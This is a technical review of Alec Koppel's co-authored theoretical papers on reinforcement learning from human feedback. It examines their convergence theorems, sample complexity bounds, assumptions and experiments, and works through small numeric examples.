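# Alec Koppel's theoretical work on RLHF: convergence, sample complexity and optimality gaps

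## Koppel's alignment papers and the kinds of guarantee they offer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's choices between pairs of outputs. A second model learns from those choices to score outputs, and the system then learns to produce outputs that score well. Developers use RLHF to make language models more helpful and less harmful, and much of what they know about it comes from trying it out. A smaller body of work studies mathematically how quickly the training settles, how much data it needs, and how far the result falls short of the best possible one.

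Alec Koppel, a researcher in optimization and reinforcement learning, has co-written at least six papers on alignment since 2023. Most of them contain theorems about convergence, sample complexity or optimality gaps. Koppel is not the first author of any of the six.

Koppel came to language models from electrical engineering. A CV that Koppel posted in 2024 lists a 2017 doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania, supervised by Alejandro Ribeiro, with a thesis titled *Stochastic Optimization for Multi-Agent Statistical Learning and Control*. Stochastic optimization improves a solution step by step using random samples of the data, without processing all of it. In the multi-agent version, many machines each hold part of the data and have to coordinate. Koppel then spent four years at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and nine months working on supply chains at Amazon, before becoming a research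 lead in JP Morgan's AI Research group in June 2022. A January 2026 paper lists Koppel's affiliation as the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and notes that the work was done while Koppel was at JP Morgan.

The closest precursor to the alignment papers is a study of actor-critic methods, which Harshat Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro presented at a workshop in 2019 and published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2023. In these methods, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. Each learns from the other while both are still being trained, which makes it hard to work out how many samples the pair needs. The study addressed this question, and theorists are still working on it. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026) cites the study. On a personal website, Koppel expresses an interest in questions that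 "bridge the gap between theoretically justified and practically useful", which is a fair standard for judging the alignment papers.

In date order they are:

- In August 2023 Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, with Koppel third of seven authors, wrote RLHF as two nested optimization problems, the reward outside and the behaviour inside, and proved a convergence rate for an algorithm that works on both.
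- Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, with Koppel fourth of eight, proved that a single reward model must shortchange some groups when people's preferences differ.
- The nested formulation reached language models in June 2024, when Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, with Koppel fifth of eight, reduced it to a single problem that is cheap enough to run.
- In October 2024 Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, with Koppel third of seven, steered a frozen language model with a reward for each successive token (a word or piece of a word).
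- Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Collab*, with Koppel fourth of ten, switched between several ready-made models from one token to the next and bounded the loss against an ideal policy.
- Most recently Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, with Koppel last of four, went back to the nested problem with a cheaper algorithm and counted the samples it uses.

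Souradip Chakraborty of the University of Maryland is first author of three of these papers and second author of a fourth. Furong Huang, also at Maryland, co-wrote the first five.

### The RLHF pipeline

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to pick actions. For a language model, each action is the choice of the next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. A complete sequence of actions, called a trajectory, is a finished response.

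The standard pipeline has three steps. First, developers take a model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on good examples of the task, such as dialogue or summaries, to produce the reference model. Second, the reference model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many of these choices, developers use them to fit a reward model, a function that gives any response a numerical score. Third, they train the policy to produce responses that score highly.

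To get from picks to numbers, the second step needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, describes as the foundational preference model for RLHF. If response A has reward r(A) and response B has reward r(B), then

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Suppose two responses have rewards of 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the probability that the first is preferred is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, not the absolute level of any reward.

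Training adjusts the reward model to make the average penalty over the whole dataset as small as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice, so less likely choices are penalized more. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B.

All this depends on the logistic function, the S-shaped curve that turns reward gaps into probabilities. Kallus (2025) points out in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that the wrong curve can bias the rewards and misalign the policy trained on them. If people facing a true gap of 1 pick the better response 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry fit will give a gap of about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. Stretching every gap by the same factor would do limited harm, but stretching small gaps more than large ones can change which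 policy ranks highest.

The third step does not simply maximize reward. The reward model learned from responses that the reference model wrote, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy drifts away from them. So developers subtract a penalty:

score = average reward − β × KL(policy, reference).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's probability, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

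In the same two-response example, suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often and β is 1. A policy identical to the reference has an average reward of 1.5 and no penalty, so it scores 1.5. A policy that always writes A has a reward of 2 but a penalty of 0.69, so it scores 1.31, which is worse than not training at all. The best policy writes A 73% of the time, with an average reward of 1.73, a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 1.62. In general, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β at 0.1, this formula puts the probability of A above 99.9%.

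The later papers make heavy use of that closed-form solution. Xu and colleagues apply it while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights, a technique called controlled decoding. Ding and colleagues build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy and so removes the need for a separate reward model.

The three steps can also repeat. The policy generates new pairs, people judge them, and the reward model is trained again. The reward model's data then depend on the policy, which depends on the reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues argue in PARL that earlier methods ignored this loop and so optimized the wrong objective.

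### What each kind of theorem settles

A gradient method adjusts a policy to raise its score, and convergence to a stationary point means that the gradient of the score shrinks toward zero. The gradient is zero at the best policy, but also at saddle points and at local maxima, where a policy is better only than those close to it. If the best policy scores 5 and a local maximum scores 1, an algorithm can satisfy the theorem and still end up 4 short. The main theorems of both PARL and the 2026 paper by Zeng and colleagues guarantee this kind of convergence. In 2020 Koppel published *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* with Kaiqing Zhang and others. "Global" in that title means that the algorithm may start from any policy, though the one it reaches is only guaranteed to be almost locally optimal.

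Convergence to the global optimum is a much stronger result and requires extra structure. A common choice is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least some constant times the gap between the policy's value and the best value. If the constant is 2 and the policy's value is 4 below the best, the squared gradient is at least 8. The gradient can therefore be zero only at a global optimum. A real training problem may not satisfy this condition, and theorists sometimes change the problem so that it does. Zeng and colleagues add a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices, then fade it out because the solution with the bonus can be a poor one for the original problem. Even a global optimum is only the best policy for the score as written, so it is wrong if the reward model has learned the wrong thing.

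A convergence rate describes how the error shrinks with the number of update steps. If the error is of order 1/T after T steps, for instance, it falls tenfold when the steps increase tenfold. Sample complexity is the number of trajectories, responses or comparisons that suffice for an accuracy ε. The two are easy to confuse, but algorithms with the same convergence rate can need very different amounts of data. An algorithm that takes 1,000 steps and draws 64 trajectories for each uses 64,000 trajectories. If each step contains ten inner steps that draw 64 trajectories each, the total is 640,000, even though the rate in outer steps is the same.

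The papers sometimes blur the difference between iterations and samples. PARL's abstract gives "sample complexity bounds" of order 1/T, but T counts only the algorithm's outer updates, each of which requires a series of inner updates with their own trajectories. A comparison table by Zeng and colleagues, including Koppel, lists an iteration complexity for PARL but no sample complexity. Their own algorithm has no inner loop and draws two samples per step, so its step and sample counts differ only by a factor of two. It needs on the order of ε^−3 samples when the randomness bonus stays fixed and ε^−10 when the bonus fades, where ε is the size of the squared gradient. For ε = 0.1, that is a thousand samples versus ten billion, ignoring constants. Both bounds guarantee only that the algorithm reaches a stationary point.

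A sample complexity bound also depends on what counts as a sample. A sample may be a trajectory, which takes computing time to draw, or a comparison, which takes a person's attention. A bound on the number of trajectories limits the number of human judgments only if the algorithm links the two.

Some theorems bound how far the final policy is from the best one, without describing how training gets there. This distance, the suboptimality gap, is the best policy's score minus the final policy's score. In the example with two responses, the reference model has a gap of 0.12, and the policy that always writes A has a gap of 0.31. An upper bound guarantees that the gap is no larger than some expression, so it is useful only if that expression is small enough. When all rewards lie between 1 and 2, for example, a guarantee of "at most 3" is true but useless. "Best" also needs a definition, since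 a policy may come close to the best that a given set of models can do and still be far from what people want. In Collab, Chakraborty and colleagues prove an upper bound that includes a term for the mismatch between the target reward and the rewards behind the available models.

A lower bound, by contrast, shows that the gap cannot fall below some positive number. If the bound holds even with unlimited data and perfect optimization, the gap comes from the method itself, and more data or better optimization cannot eliminate it. Chakraborty and colleagues prove such a bound in MaxMin-RLHF for RLHF that uses one reward model for several groups of people. The bound may be too small to matter in practice, though, and it applies only to the method in the theorem, so another method may achieve a smaller gap.

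GenARM contains a different kind of theorem, about what a model can represent. An ordinary reward model scores finished responses, so it is hard to use with a system that writes one token at a time. Xu and colleagues require the reward to be the log-probability that a second language model gives to the response, because a log-probability splits into a sum over tokens. They prove that this requirement loses no generality in principle, since any reward function becomes a log-probability after a shift that depends only on the prompt, and such a shift changes neither the comparisons between responses nor the best policy. For example, if a prompt has two possible responses with rewards 2 and 1, the shifted rewards are −0.31 and −1.31, the logarithms of 0.73 and 0.27, and the gap is still 1.

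The theorem guarantees that a suitable token-level reward exists, but not that training on a finite set of comparisons will find it. GenARM also departs from the closed-form solution when it generates text. At each token, it multiplies the base model's probabilities by a power of the reward model's and normalizes the result. The closed-form solution normalizes once over complete responses, which generally gives a different distribution. The evidence that GenARM works despite these gaps is experimental. Xu and colleagues report that it matches DPO and that a reward model with 7 billion parameters can steer a frozen model with 70 billion.

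## The convergence theorem for training reward and policy together

PARL, the earliest of the six papers, studies the loop in which the reward model shapes the policy and the policy generates the reward model's next data. Ordinary RLHF treats each batch of comparisons as fixed while it fits the reward. PARL proposes fitting the reward while accounting for how the data will shift in response.

*Aligning Agent Policy with Externalities* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the paper, framed the problem more generally than RLHF. It describes a principal who sets incentives and an agent who responds to them. In one example, a designer places a workbench so that a robot arm will use little energy. In another, a government sets tax rates while households decide how much to work and buy. By the time the paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations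 in 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues had renamed it PARL and focused it on human preferences.

### Two nested problems

The mathematical form is bilevel optimization, in which the objective depends on the solution of a second, inner problem. Write ν for the parameters of the reward model and θ for those of the policy. The inner problem is to find the best policy for a given reward:

θ*(ν) = the θ that maximizes V(ν, θ),

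where V is the average total reward that policy θ earns when reward model ν does the scoring. The outer problem is to choose the ν that maximizes G(ν, θ*(ν)). For RLHF, G is the average log-probability that the reward model assigns to people's choices between pairs of trajectories, and the pairs come from the policy θ*(ν).

The gradient of G has two parts because ν affects G in two ways. The first part measures how the reward model's predictions change for the current pairs, which is ordinary reward fitting. The second measures how the pairs change, and ordinary RLHF leaves it out.

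To compute the second part, one has to know how the best policy moves when the reward changes. There is usually no formula for θ*(ν), but at the best policy the gradient of V with respect to θ is zero. This has to remain true as ν changes, so the derivative of that gradient with respect to ν is also zero:

∇²νθ V + ∇θ*(ν) · ∇²θ V = 0,

and therefore

∇θ*(ν) = −∇²νθ V · (∇²θ V)⁻¹.

The Hessian ∇²θ V is the matrix of second derivatives of V with respect to the policy parameters. The mixed matrix ∇²νθ V describes how the policy's gradient changes with the reward. Substituting this expression into the second part gives the hypergradient, the full gradient of G that accounts for how the inner solution changes.

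The earlier example with responses A and B illustrates the formula. It uses a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference model that writes each response half the time, although PARL's own inner problem has no such penalty. Let g be the reward gap, p the probability of writing A, and θ = log(p/(1 − p)) the log-odds of A. The slope of the inner objective is p(1 − p)(g − θ), so the best policy has θ = g. At g = 1, the mixed derivative is 0.197 and the Hessian is −0.197, so the formula gives 1. Raising the gap by 0.1 therefore raises the best policy's log-odds by 0.1, which agrees with θ = g.

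Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, describe PARL's objective as a corrected one for learning rewards. The same example suggests that the correction can introduce an error. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a true gap of 1, ordinary fitting with plenty of data gives g = 1. At that point the first part of the hypergradient is zero, but the second is about −0.02. When the policy produces two copies of the same response, the person's choice is a coin flip and the average penalty is 0.69, compared with 0.58 for a pair of A and B. A smaller gap makes the policy produce more of these mixed pairs, which are easier to predict, so G peaks at a gap of about 0.8 and a perfect solution to the bilevel problem would get the reward wrong.

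Throwing out identical pairs removes the effect in this example. But with more responses, some pairs are usually easier to predict than others, and the incentive to produce them returns. The second part makes more sense when no available reward model can fit people's choices everywhere, because it then favours policies for whose behaviour the reward model predicts those choices well, though that behaviour may not be good.

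### The algorithm and its rate

The algorithm, A-PARL, repeats three steps:

1. With the reward parameters ν held fixed, take K policy-gradient steps, each using N sampled trajectories. The result approximates θ*(ν).
2. At that approximate policy, compute the Hessian and the mixed derivatives of V.
3. Combine them into an approximate hypergradient and move ν one step along it.

Theorem 1 says that after T rounds

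average of ‖∇G(νₜ, θ*(νₜ))‖² ≤ (C₁ + C₂)/T.

C₁ depends on how far the initial value of G is from the best one, and C₂ depends on the error from stopping the inner loop early. If the two add up to 50, the average squared hypergradient over 1,000 rounds is at most 0.05. At least one round must then have a squared hypergradient that low, but it may not be the last round, and the algorithm returns the last ν.

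A small hypergradient means only that slight changes to the reward parameters would barely improve G. In the two-response example, a reward gap of 10 is ten times the correct value, and the resulting policy writes A more than 99.99% of the time. The policy then produces almost no mixed pairs to learn from, so G is nearly flat. The squared hypergradient is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is excellent by the theorem's measure.

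Much of the proof deals with the unfinished inner loop. Because the loop stops early, the algorithm evaluates the hypergradient at the wrong policy and also samples trajectories from the wrong policy. Chakraborty and colleagues present their handling of the sampling error as the main departure from earlier bilevel analyses. They add up the difference between the wrong policy and the correct one over every step of a trajectory. If two language models' next-token distributions differ by at most 0.001 in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), their distributions over 500-token responses can differ by up to 0.5. Long trajectories also inflate the constants. C₂ includes the fourth power of the trajectory length, which for 500 tokens is about 6 × 10¹⁰.

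The inner loop also has to get longer. Each inner step multiplies the bound on the remaining error by a factor η < 1, so with a fixed number of steps K, every round would leave the same error and the overall bound would level off above zero. The proof therefore sets K = t + 1 in round t, counting from zero, which means 1,000 rounds take 500,500 inner steps. Halving the overall bound takes twice as many rounds but about four times as many inner steps.

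That growth comes from a convenient choice in the proof, not from the problem itself. If η is 0.9, 66 inner steps per round shrink the leftover error a thousandfold, for a total of 66,000 steps over 1,000 rounds. Gaur and colleagues let K grow only logarithmically with the required accuracy, as do Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*.

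The theorem does not bound the number of samples needed. N appears in the algorithm but not in the bound, because the theorem assumes oracle access to exact gradients and Hessians. In a remark, Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that these quantities depend on unknown dynamics and that only sampled estimates are available in practice, but they analyse the exact version for simplicity. Neither of the later papers lists a sample complexity for PARL, and Amrit Singh Bedi is an author of both PARL and the paper by Gaur and colleagues.

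### What the inner problem has to look like

Some of the theorem's assumptions are mild. Rewards must be bounded and change smoothly with ν, and the policy's log-probabilities must have bounded, smooth derivatives. A neural language model could plausibly satisfy these conditions if its weights stay within a bounded region, though the constants might be enormous. The proof also requires the gradient of G to change smoothly with ν. The printed assumption covers only changes in the policy, but adding the missing condition, which is a common one, would fill the gap.

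The demanding assumptions are that the inner problem has a unique best policy and satisfies the PL condition, and that every eigenvalue of its Hessian stays at least a fixed distance from zero. A zero eigenvalue means V has no curvature in some direction. The Hessian then has no inverse, so the hypergradient formula, which uses that inverse, is undefined.

Chakraborty and colleagues accept that uniqueness limits them to tabular policies, which store a separate entry for each state and action, or softmax policies, which turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing. They argue that the PL condition holds for common parameterizations, citing a lemma by Jincheng Mei and colleagues on softmax policies. They also argue that the eigenvalues are bounded away from zero as long as the softmax's input features form a nonsingular matrix.

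This defence has a problem even with only two responses. Suppose their rewards differ by 1 and there is no KL penalty, as in PARL. If the policy picks the better response with probability p, the gradient with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), and the policy's value is 1 − p below the optimum. The squared gradient divided by that shortfall is p²(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.001 when p is 0.999. This ratio approaches 0 as p approaches 1, so no positive constant satisfies the PL condition for every policy.

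Worse, the best policy always writes A, which requires infinite log-odds. No finite θ* makes the gradient zero, so the derivation of the hypergradient fails at its first step. Changing the reward gap from 1 to 1.1 does not change the best policy, while changing its sign switches the policy from always A to always B. The second part of the hypergradient, PARL's main addition, should therefore be zero almost everywhere and undefined where the gap is zero.

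A KL penalty or a bonus for randomness fixes this by keeping the best policy away from the extremes. With the penalty restored and the log-odds as the only parameter, the example satisfies all the inner conditions as long as p stays between 30% and 85%. So the theorem covers some problems, though this example is very small.

The eigenvalue condition fails again if the softmax has a separate score for each response, as it usually does. Adding the same number to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the best scores are not unique and the Hessian always has a zero eigenvalue. The proposed test does not detect this because the feature matrix is the identity, which is nonsingular.

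Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have the same kind of flatness. In an attention layer, doubling the value matrix and halving the output matrix doesn't change any output. Any best setting of the weights therefore belongs to a continuous family of equally good settings, and the Hessian there is singular, so the uniqueness and eigenvalue conditions are false for these models. The PL condition can hold despite flat directions, but since it fails for an unpenalized softmax over two responses, there is little reason to expect it to hold across all the weights of a language model.

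Later authors describe these restrictions differently. Gaur and colleagues, who treat the inner problem as minimizing negative reward, write that PARL requires this problem to be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with at least a minimum curvature everywhere. PARL assumes less than this, although its conditions do imply a bowl shape near the best policy. Gaur and colleagues also list PARL as not covering continuous state and action spaces, while Saxena and colleagues list it as covering them.

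Saxena and colleagues drop the requirement of a unique best policy, but they still assume the PL condition for the inner problem and a nonsingular Hessian at whichever optimum the algorithm follows. They point out that without some such stability, the best policy could jump when the reward changes slightly, and the outer problem would have no meaningful gradient. Their condition is weaker than PARL's, but the flat directions in a transformer violate it too. Strong assumptions like PARL's are common; according to *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), most existing analyses still need convexity, smoothness or other strong conditions on the inner problem.

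### An error in the printed Hessian

PARL's formula for the Hessian is also missing a term. Let R be a trajectory's total reward and P the probability that the policy produces it. Leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, V is the average of R, and differentiating it twice gives

∇²θ V = average of R × (∇² log P + ∇ log P · ∇ log Pᵀ).

The last term is the outer product of the score function, ∇ log P, with itself. The early version of the paper and the version that Chakraborty and colleagues posted in April 2024 both omit this term. The omission is an error. If every trajectory earns the same reward, V is the same for every policy and its Hessian must be zero, but the printed formula generally gives a nonzero result.

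The error can be large. With rewards of 2 and 1, no penalty and p at 0.73, the correct second derivative with respect to the log-odds is −0.09, but the printed formula gives −0.34. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't affect the correct value but changes the printed one to −20. Comparisons don't determine that constant, so an algorithm that used the printed formula would depend on an arbitrary number. Because the hypergradient divides by the Hessian, a large enough constant would reduce the hypergradient's second part to almost nothing.

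The 1/T rate still holds after the correction, because the missing term is bounded and smooth under the paper's own assumptions, and restoring it changes only the constants. The eigenvalue argument is harder to repair, because Chakraborty and colleagues make it by substituting a softmax policy into the incomplete formula. When p is 0.5, the printed formula gives −0.375, but the correct value is zero. A policy that is undecided between the two responses therefore violates the eigenvalue condition before training begins.

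### Tests on simulated robots

The experiments use four simulated robot tasks and no language model. Two come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where a two-legged walker and a cheetah-like robot learn to move forward quickly. The other two come from Meta-World, where a robot arm opens a door or presses a button.

The human feedback is also simulated. A program compares two trajectories using the task's true reward, and its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with some added human failings, such as mistakes and short-sightedness. Researchers can therefore measure progress against the true reward, but the simulated feedback largely follows the preference model that the algorithm assumes.

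Chakraborty and colleagues compare A-PARL with two existing methods over five random seeds. PEBBLE explores before it receives any feedback, then relabels its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. SURF adds artificially varied copies of the data and labels some comparisons automatically. A-PARL came close to the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, and it did so with up to 63% fewer samples than the baselines.

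Chakraborty and colleagues limited SURF's augmented data to make what they considered a fair comparison, and they say that more and better augmentation could improve its results significantly. The comparison with PEBBLE is more informative because PEBBLE also collects new preference comparisons as its policy improves. A-PARL adds the second part of the hypergradient, and the results suggest that some version of it helps on these tasks.

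The experiments, however, used a different version of the algorithm from the one in the theorem. The policies were neural networks with up to 1,024 units per layer, trained with soft actor-critic, a method that rewards randomness as well as task performance. A weight matrix connecting two layers of that size has about a million entries, so its Hessian has about a trillion. Chakraborty and colleagues used standard software for differentiating through an inner training loop, along with first-order approximations, which avoid second derivatives. Gaur and colleagues cite PARL as an example of this practice and ask how much such approximations reduce performance. Theorem 1 does not bound that reduction, because it covers only the exact hypergradient.

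## Sample counts and the step to language models

PARL's theorem counts outer updates and assumes exact gradients, so it doesn't show how much data to collect. Three later papers estimate the gradients from sampled trajectories and count the samples. Vaneet Aggarwal of Purdue University co-wrote all three, without Koppel.

### From update counts to sample counts

The first two papers use a penalty method, which avoids PARL's Hessian by training two policies for each reward model. One maximizes the reward V, and the other maximizes V + σG, where G is the reward-fitting objective and σ is a small number. The algorithm takes the difference between the two policies in V's gradient with respect to the reward parameters, then divides by σ to approximate the second part of the hypergradient. In the two-response example with a reward gap of 1 and σ = 0.1, the second policy writes A 72.9% of the time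 and the first 73.1%. The difference of −0.002, divided by 0.1, gives −0.02, which matches the exact formula.

In *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024) aim for the best reward model, not just a stationary point. They require the squared gap between the reward-fitting objective's best value and the value reached to be at most ε. Their algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−7/2) samples, which is roughly 10 million for a gap of 0.1 (ε = 0.01) and 10^14 for a gap of 0.01 (ε = 0.0001).

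The global guarantee relies on a strong assumption called weak gradient domination, which requires the size of the gradient to be at least some constant times the optimality gap. This is weaker than the PL condition when optimality gaps are small, but it still rules out any stationary point that is not a global optimum. Even with two responses, PARL's objective has such a point at a reward gap of about 3.4, where the hypergradient is zero but the objective is 0.06 below its best value.

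In 2025 Gaur and colleagues returned to PARL's criterion, an average squared hypergradient of at most ε, but allowed an additional error from the network that estimates future reward. They assume that V + σG satisfies the PL condition in the policy parameters for every small σ, that its derivatives are smooth, and that the policy gives every action at least a minimum probability. They bound the number of samples by ε^(−3), up to logarithmic factors. A smaller σ makes the penalty approximation more accurate, but dividing by σ magnifies the sampling noise, so keeping both errors near ε takes about ε^(−2) samples in each of about ε^(−1) outer steps.

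They present this as the first sample complexity bound for bilevel reinforcement learning with parameterized policies. Their comparison table lists an earlier bound of ε^(−3.5) for finite state and action spaces, so the new part is the extension to continuous spaces. Four of the five authors had already published the 2024 bound for continuous spaces, though it used a different criterion.

In July 2026 Saxena and colleagues removed the trade-off by adding a bonus for randomness, weighted by τ, to the inner problem. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the total future reward after taking that action. Differentiating this formula shows how the best policy responds to a change in the reward, without inverting a Hessian. In the two-response example with τ = 1, raising A's reward by 0.1 raises the log-probability of A by about 0.1 × (1 − 0.73),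 or 0.027. An algorithm can learn the quantities in the formula from samples, much as it learns Q.

Because there is no division by σ, about ε^(−1) samples per outer step are enough, for a total of ε^(−2) up to logarithms. The success criterion is the same as in the 2025 paper, except that it adds an error for policies the chosen network cannot represent. More data does not remove that error. The inner problem must still satisfy the PL condition.

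The last two rates are comparable because they use the same criterion. At ε = 0.01, ε^(−3) is a million samples and ε^(−2) is ten thousand. The 2024 rate isn't comparable with them because it is for reaching a small gradient, not a small gap.

Even the hundredfold advantage excludes constant factors. The 2026 formula divides by τ, so the variance of the sampled gradient grows as 1/τ². With τ = 0.1, variance increases by a factor of 100, which is enough to cancel the advantage at this ε. Constants can also depend on model size. If one grows in proportion to the number of parameters, going from a thousand parameters to a billion multiplies the sample count by a million without changing the exponent. The bound in the 2024 theorem, for example, includes a term of order D⁷/m^(1/6) for a value network with D layers of m neurons. With two layers, reducing this term to 0.01 would take about 4 × 10²⁴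 neurons per layer, ignoring the constant in front.

The counts also combine computing and human effort. In the penalty methods, the second policy's objective includes people's choices, so every inner step needs new comparisons. The 2024 algorithm needs about ε^(−5/2) comparisons, or 100,000 at ε = 0.01. The 2026 method needs comparisons only for its outer updates, about 10,000 at the same ε.

### SAIL: one objective in place of two

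For language models, Ding and colleagues avoid the nested problem altogether, using the link between reward and policy that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced with DPO in 2023. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

where π is the best policy for the reward r, x the prompt, y the response and Z(x) the normalizing total. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. In the two-response example with β = 1, the best policy writes A 73% of the time and the reference 50%. The log-ratios are 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B, and their difference is 1, the original reward gap.

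Every policy is therefore the best policy for the reward that this formula assigns to it. Substituting the formula into the outer problem solves the inner problem automatically and leaves one objective:

J(θ) = average of log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

Here σ is the logistic function, y_w the preferred response and y_l the other one. DPO averages the same expression over a fixed dataset, while SAIL uses pairs generated by the policy being trained.

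The gradient of J therefore consists of DPO's usual gradient and a second term, T1, which accounts for how the pairs change as the policy changes. T1 multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of both responses by the log σ term, so it favours pairs whose labels the policy's implied reward predicts well. Ding and colleagues say this makes the two responses as diverse as possible and so helps exploration.

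The two-response example only partly supports that. At log-odds of 1, T1 pushes the policy toward writing A and B more evenly. Above about 2.2 it does the opposite, because the policy is so overconfident that a pair of identical responses has a lower expected loss than a mixed pair. The example also shows the same bias as with PARL, because J peaks at log-odds of 0.8 instead of 1. The SAIL paper's introduction claims convergence to the ground truth "with provable guarantees", but the paper contains no convergence theorem.

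Someone still has to label the new pairs. SAIL has three variants, named for the sources of the prompts, responses and preferences (D for dataset, P for policy, R for reward model):

- DDP keeps the dataset's responses but sometimes relabels them according to the policy's implied reward.
- DPP has the policy write new responses and label them itself.
- DPR has the policy write new responses and a separate reward model label them.

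DPP and DPR use T1. DDP and DPP add another gradient term, T3, because their labels depend on the policy. Self-labelling adds no new information about what people want. If the policy supplied all the labels, it could maximize the objective by becoming certain about every pair, whether or not people agreed. SAIL limits this by mixing the new data with ordinary DPO data. In the tests, DPP became unstable when its share of the mix exceeded 0.3 or the weight on the extra gradient exceeded 0.4.

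### Tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters

Ding and colleagues used each variant to tune Qwen1.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. DDP's win rate was 3.9% higher than DPO's, DPP's was 11.6% higher and DPR's was 11.4% higher.

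They then trained Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion) on UltraFeedback, a general dataset with 64,000 prompts. The table gives win rates for both models, along with the extra training time measured on Qwen.

| Method | Source of added responses | Source of added labels | Extra training time | Phi-3 win rate | Llama-3 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | none | none | 34.2% | 39.1% |
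| SAIL-DDP | dataset | policy | 12% | 40.9% | 36.4% |
| SAIL-DPP | policy | policy | 86% | 46.7% | 50.4% |
| SAIL-DPR | policy | reward model | 189% | 42.3% | 47.2% |

DPP and DPR beat DPO on both models, while DDP did worse than DPO on Llama-3. Gains were smaller on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. Llama-3 averaged 8.05 with DPO, 8.33 with DPP and 8.61 with DPR, but DPR scored slightly below DPO on Phi-3.

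These results are weak evidence for the bilevel idea itself. DPO trains on a fixed dataset, so DPP and DPR have the advantage of fresh responses, and DPR also has a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. A fairer baseline would be iterative DPO, which generates new responses but leaves out T1. Ding and colleagues did not make it a main baseline because of the computation it requires.

The demonstration code in the paper's appendix also differs from the formula for T1. It divides the extra term by the response's log-probability, which is negative, so the term's effect is reversed. The division also shrinks the effect, by a factor of 200 for a response with a log-probability of −200. If the experiments used this code, T1 as derived did not produce the gains.

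Ding and colleagues name two limits of their own: the method assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, and they tested no model above 8 billion parameters.

### A convergence proof for a modified SAIL

*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, published in June 2026 by Wu, Liu and colleagues, again including Aggarwal, gave the first convergence analysis. Its most widely applicable result covers SAIL's original objective and any differentiable policy. If the objective is smooth and the sampled gradients are unbiased with bounded variance, about ε^(−2) samples are enough to reach a squared gradient norm of ε, which guarantees only a stationary point.

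Unusually, the bound includes its constants. If the gradient changes at most five times as fast as the parameters and the variance is 1, the bound at ε = 0.01 gives about 11,100 steps with 1,200 samples each, or about 13 million samples. The rate without these constants would give only 10,000 samples.

To prove a global result, Wu and colleagues assume a log-linear policy. Each response has a fixed vector of d features, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of those features. Training changes only the weights, which must stay within a distance B of their starting values. The feature vectors have norm at most 1.

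Under these conditions, they prove that SAIL's objective is strongly concave (dome-shaped) when βB is below about 0.174. In this small region, the implied reward gap between two responses is at most 0.35, so the policy cannot predict a preference more lopsided than 59 to 41, which rules out the 73% preference in the running example.

They subtract a second penalty, γ × KL(reference, policy), to enlarge the region. This reverses the order of the two models in the usual RLHF penalty, so the penalty is large when the policy gives very low probability to responses that the reference produces often. The penalty adds curvature everywhere, and a large enough γ makes the whole objective strongly concave. Projected gradient ascent, which moves the weights back into the allowed set whenever they leave it, then converges linearly. Each step multiplies the bound on the squared distance from the best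 weights by a constant below 1, until sampling noise stops further progress. The resulting sample count is of order (1/ε) log(1/ε). Because ε is now the gap in the regularized objective, this count is not comparable with the ε^(−2) and ε^(−3) bounds on squared gradients.

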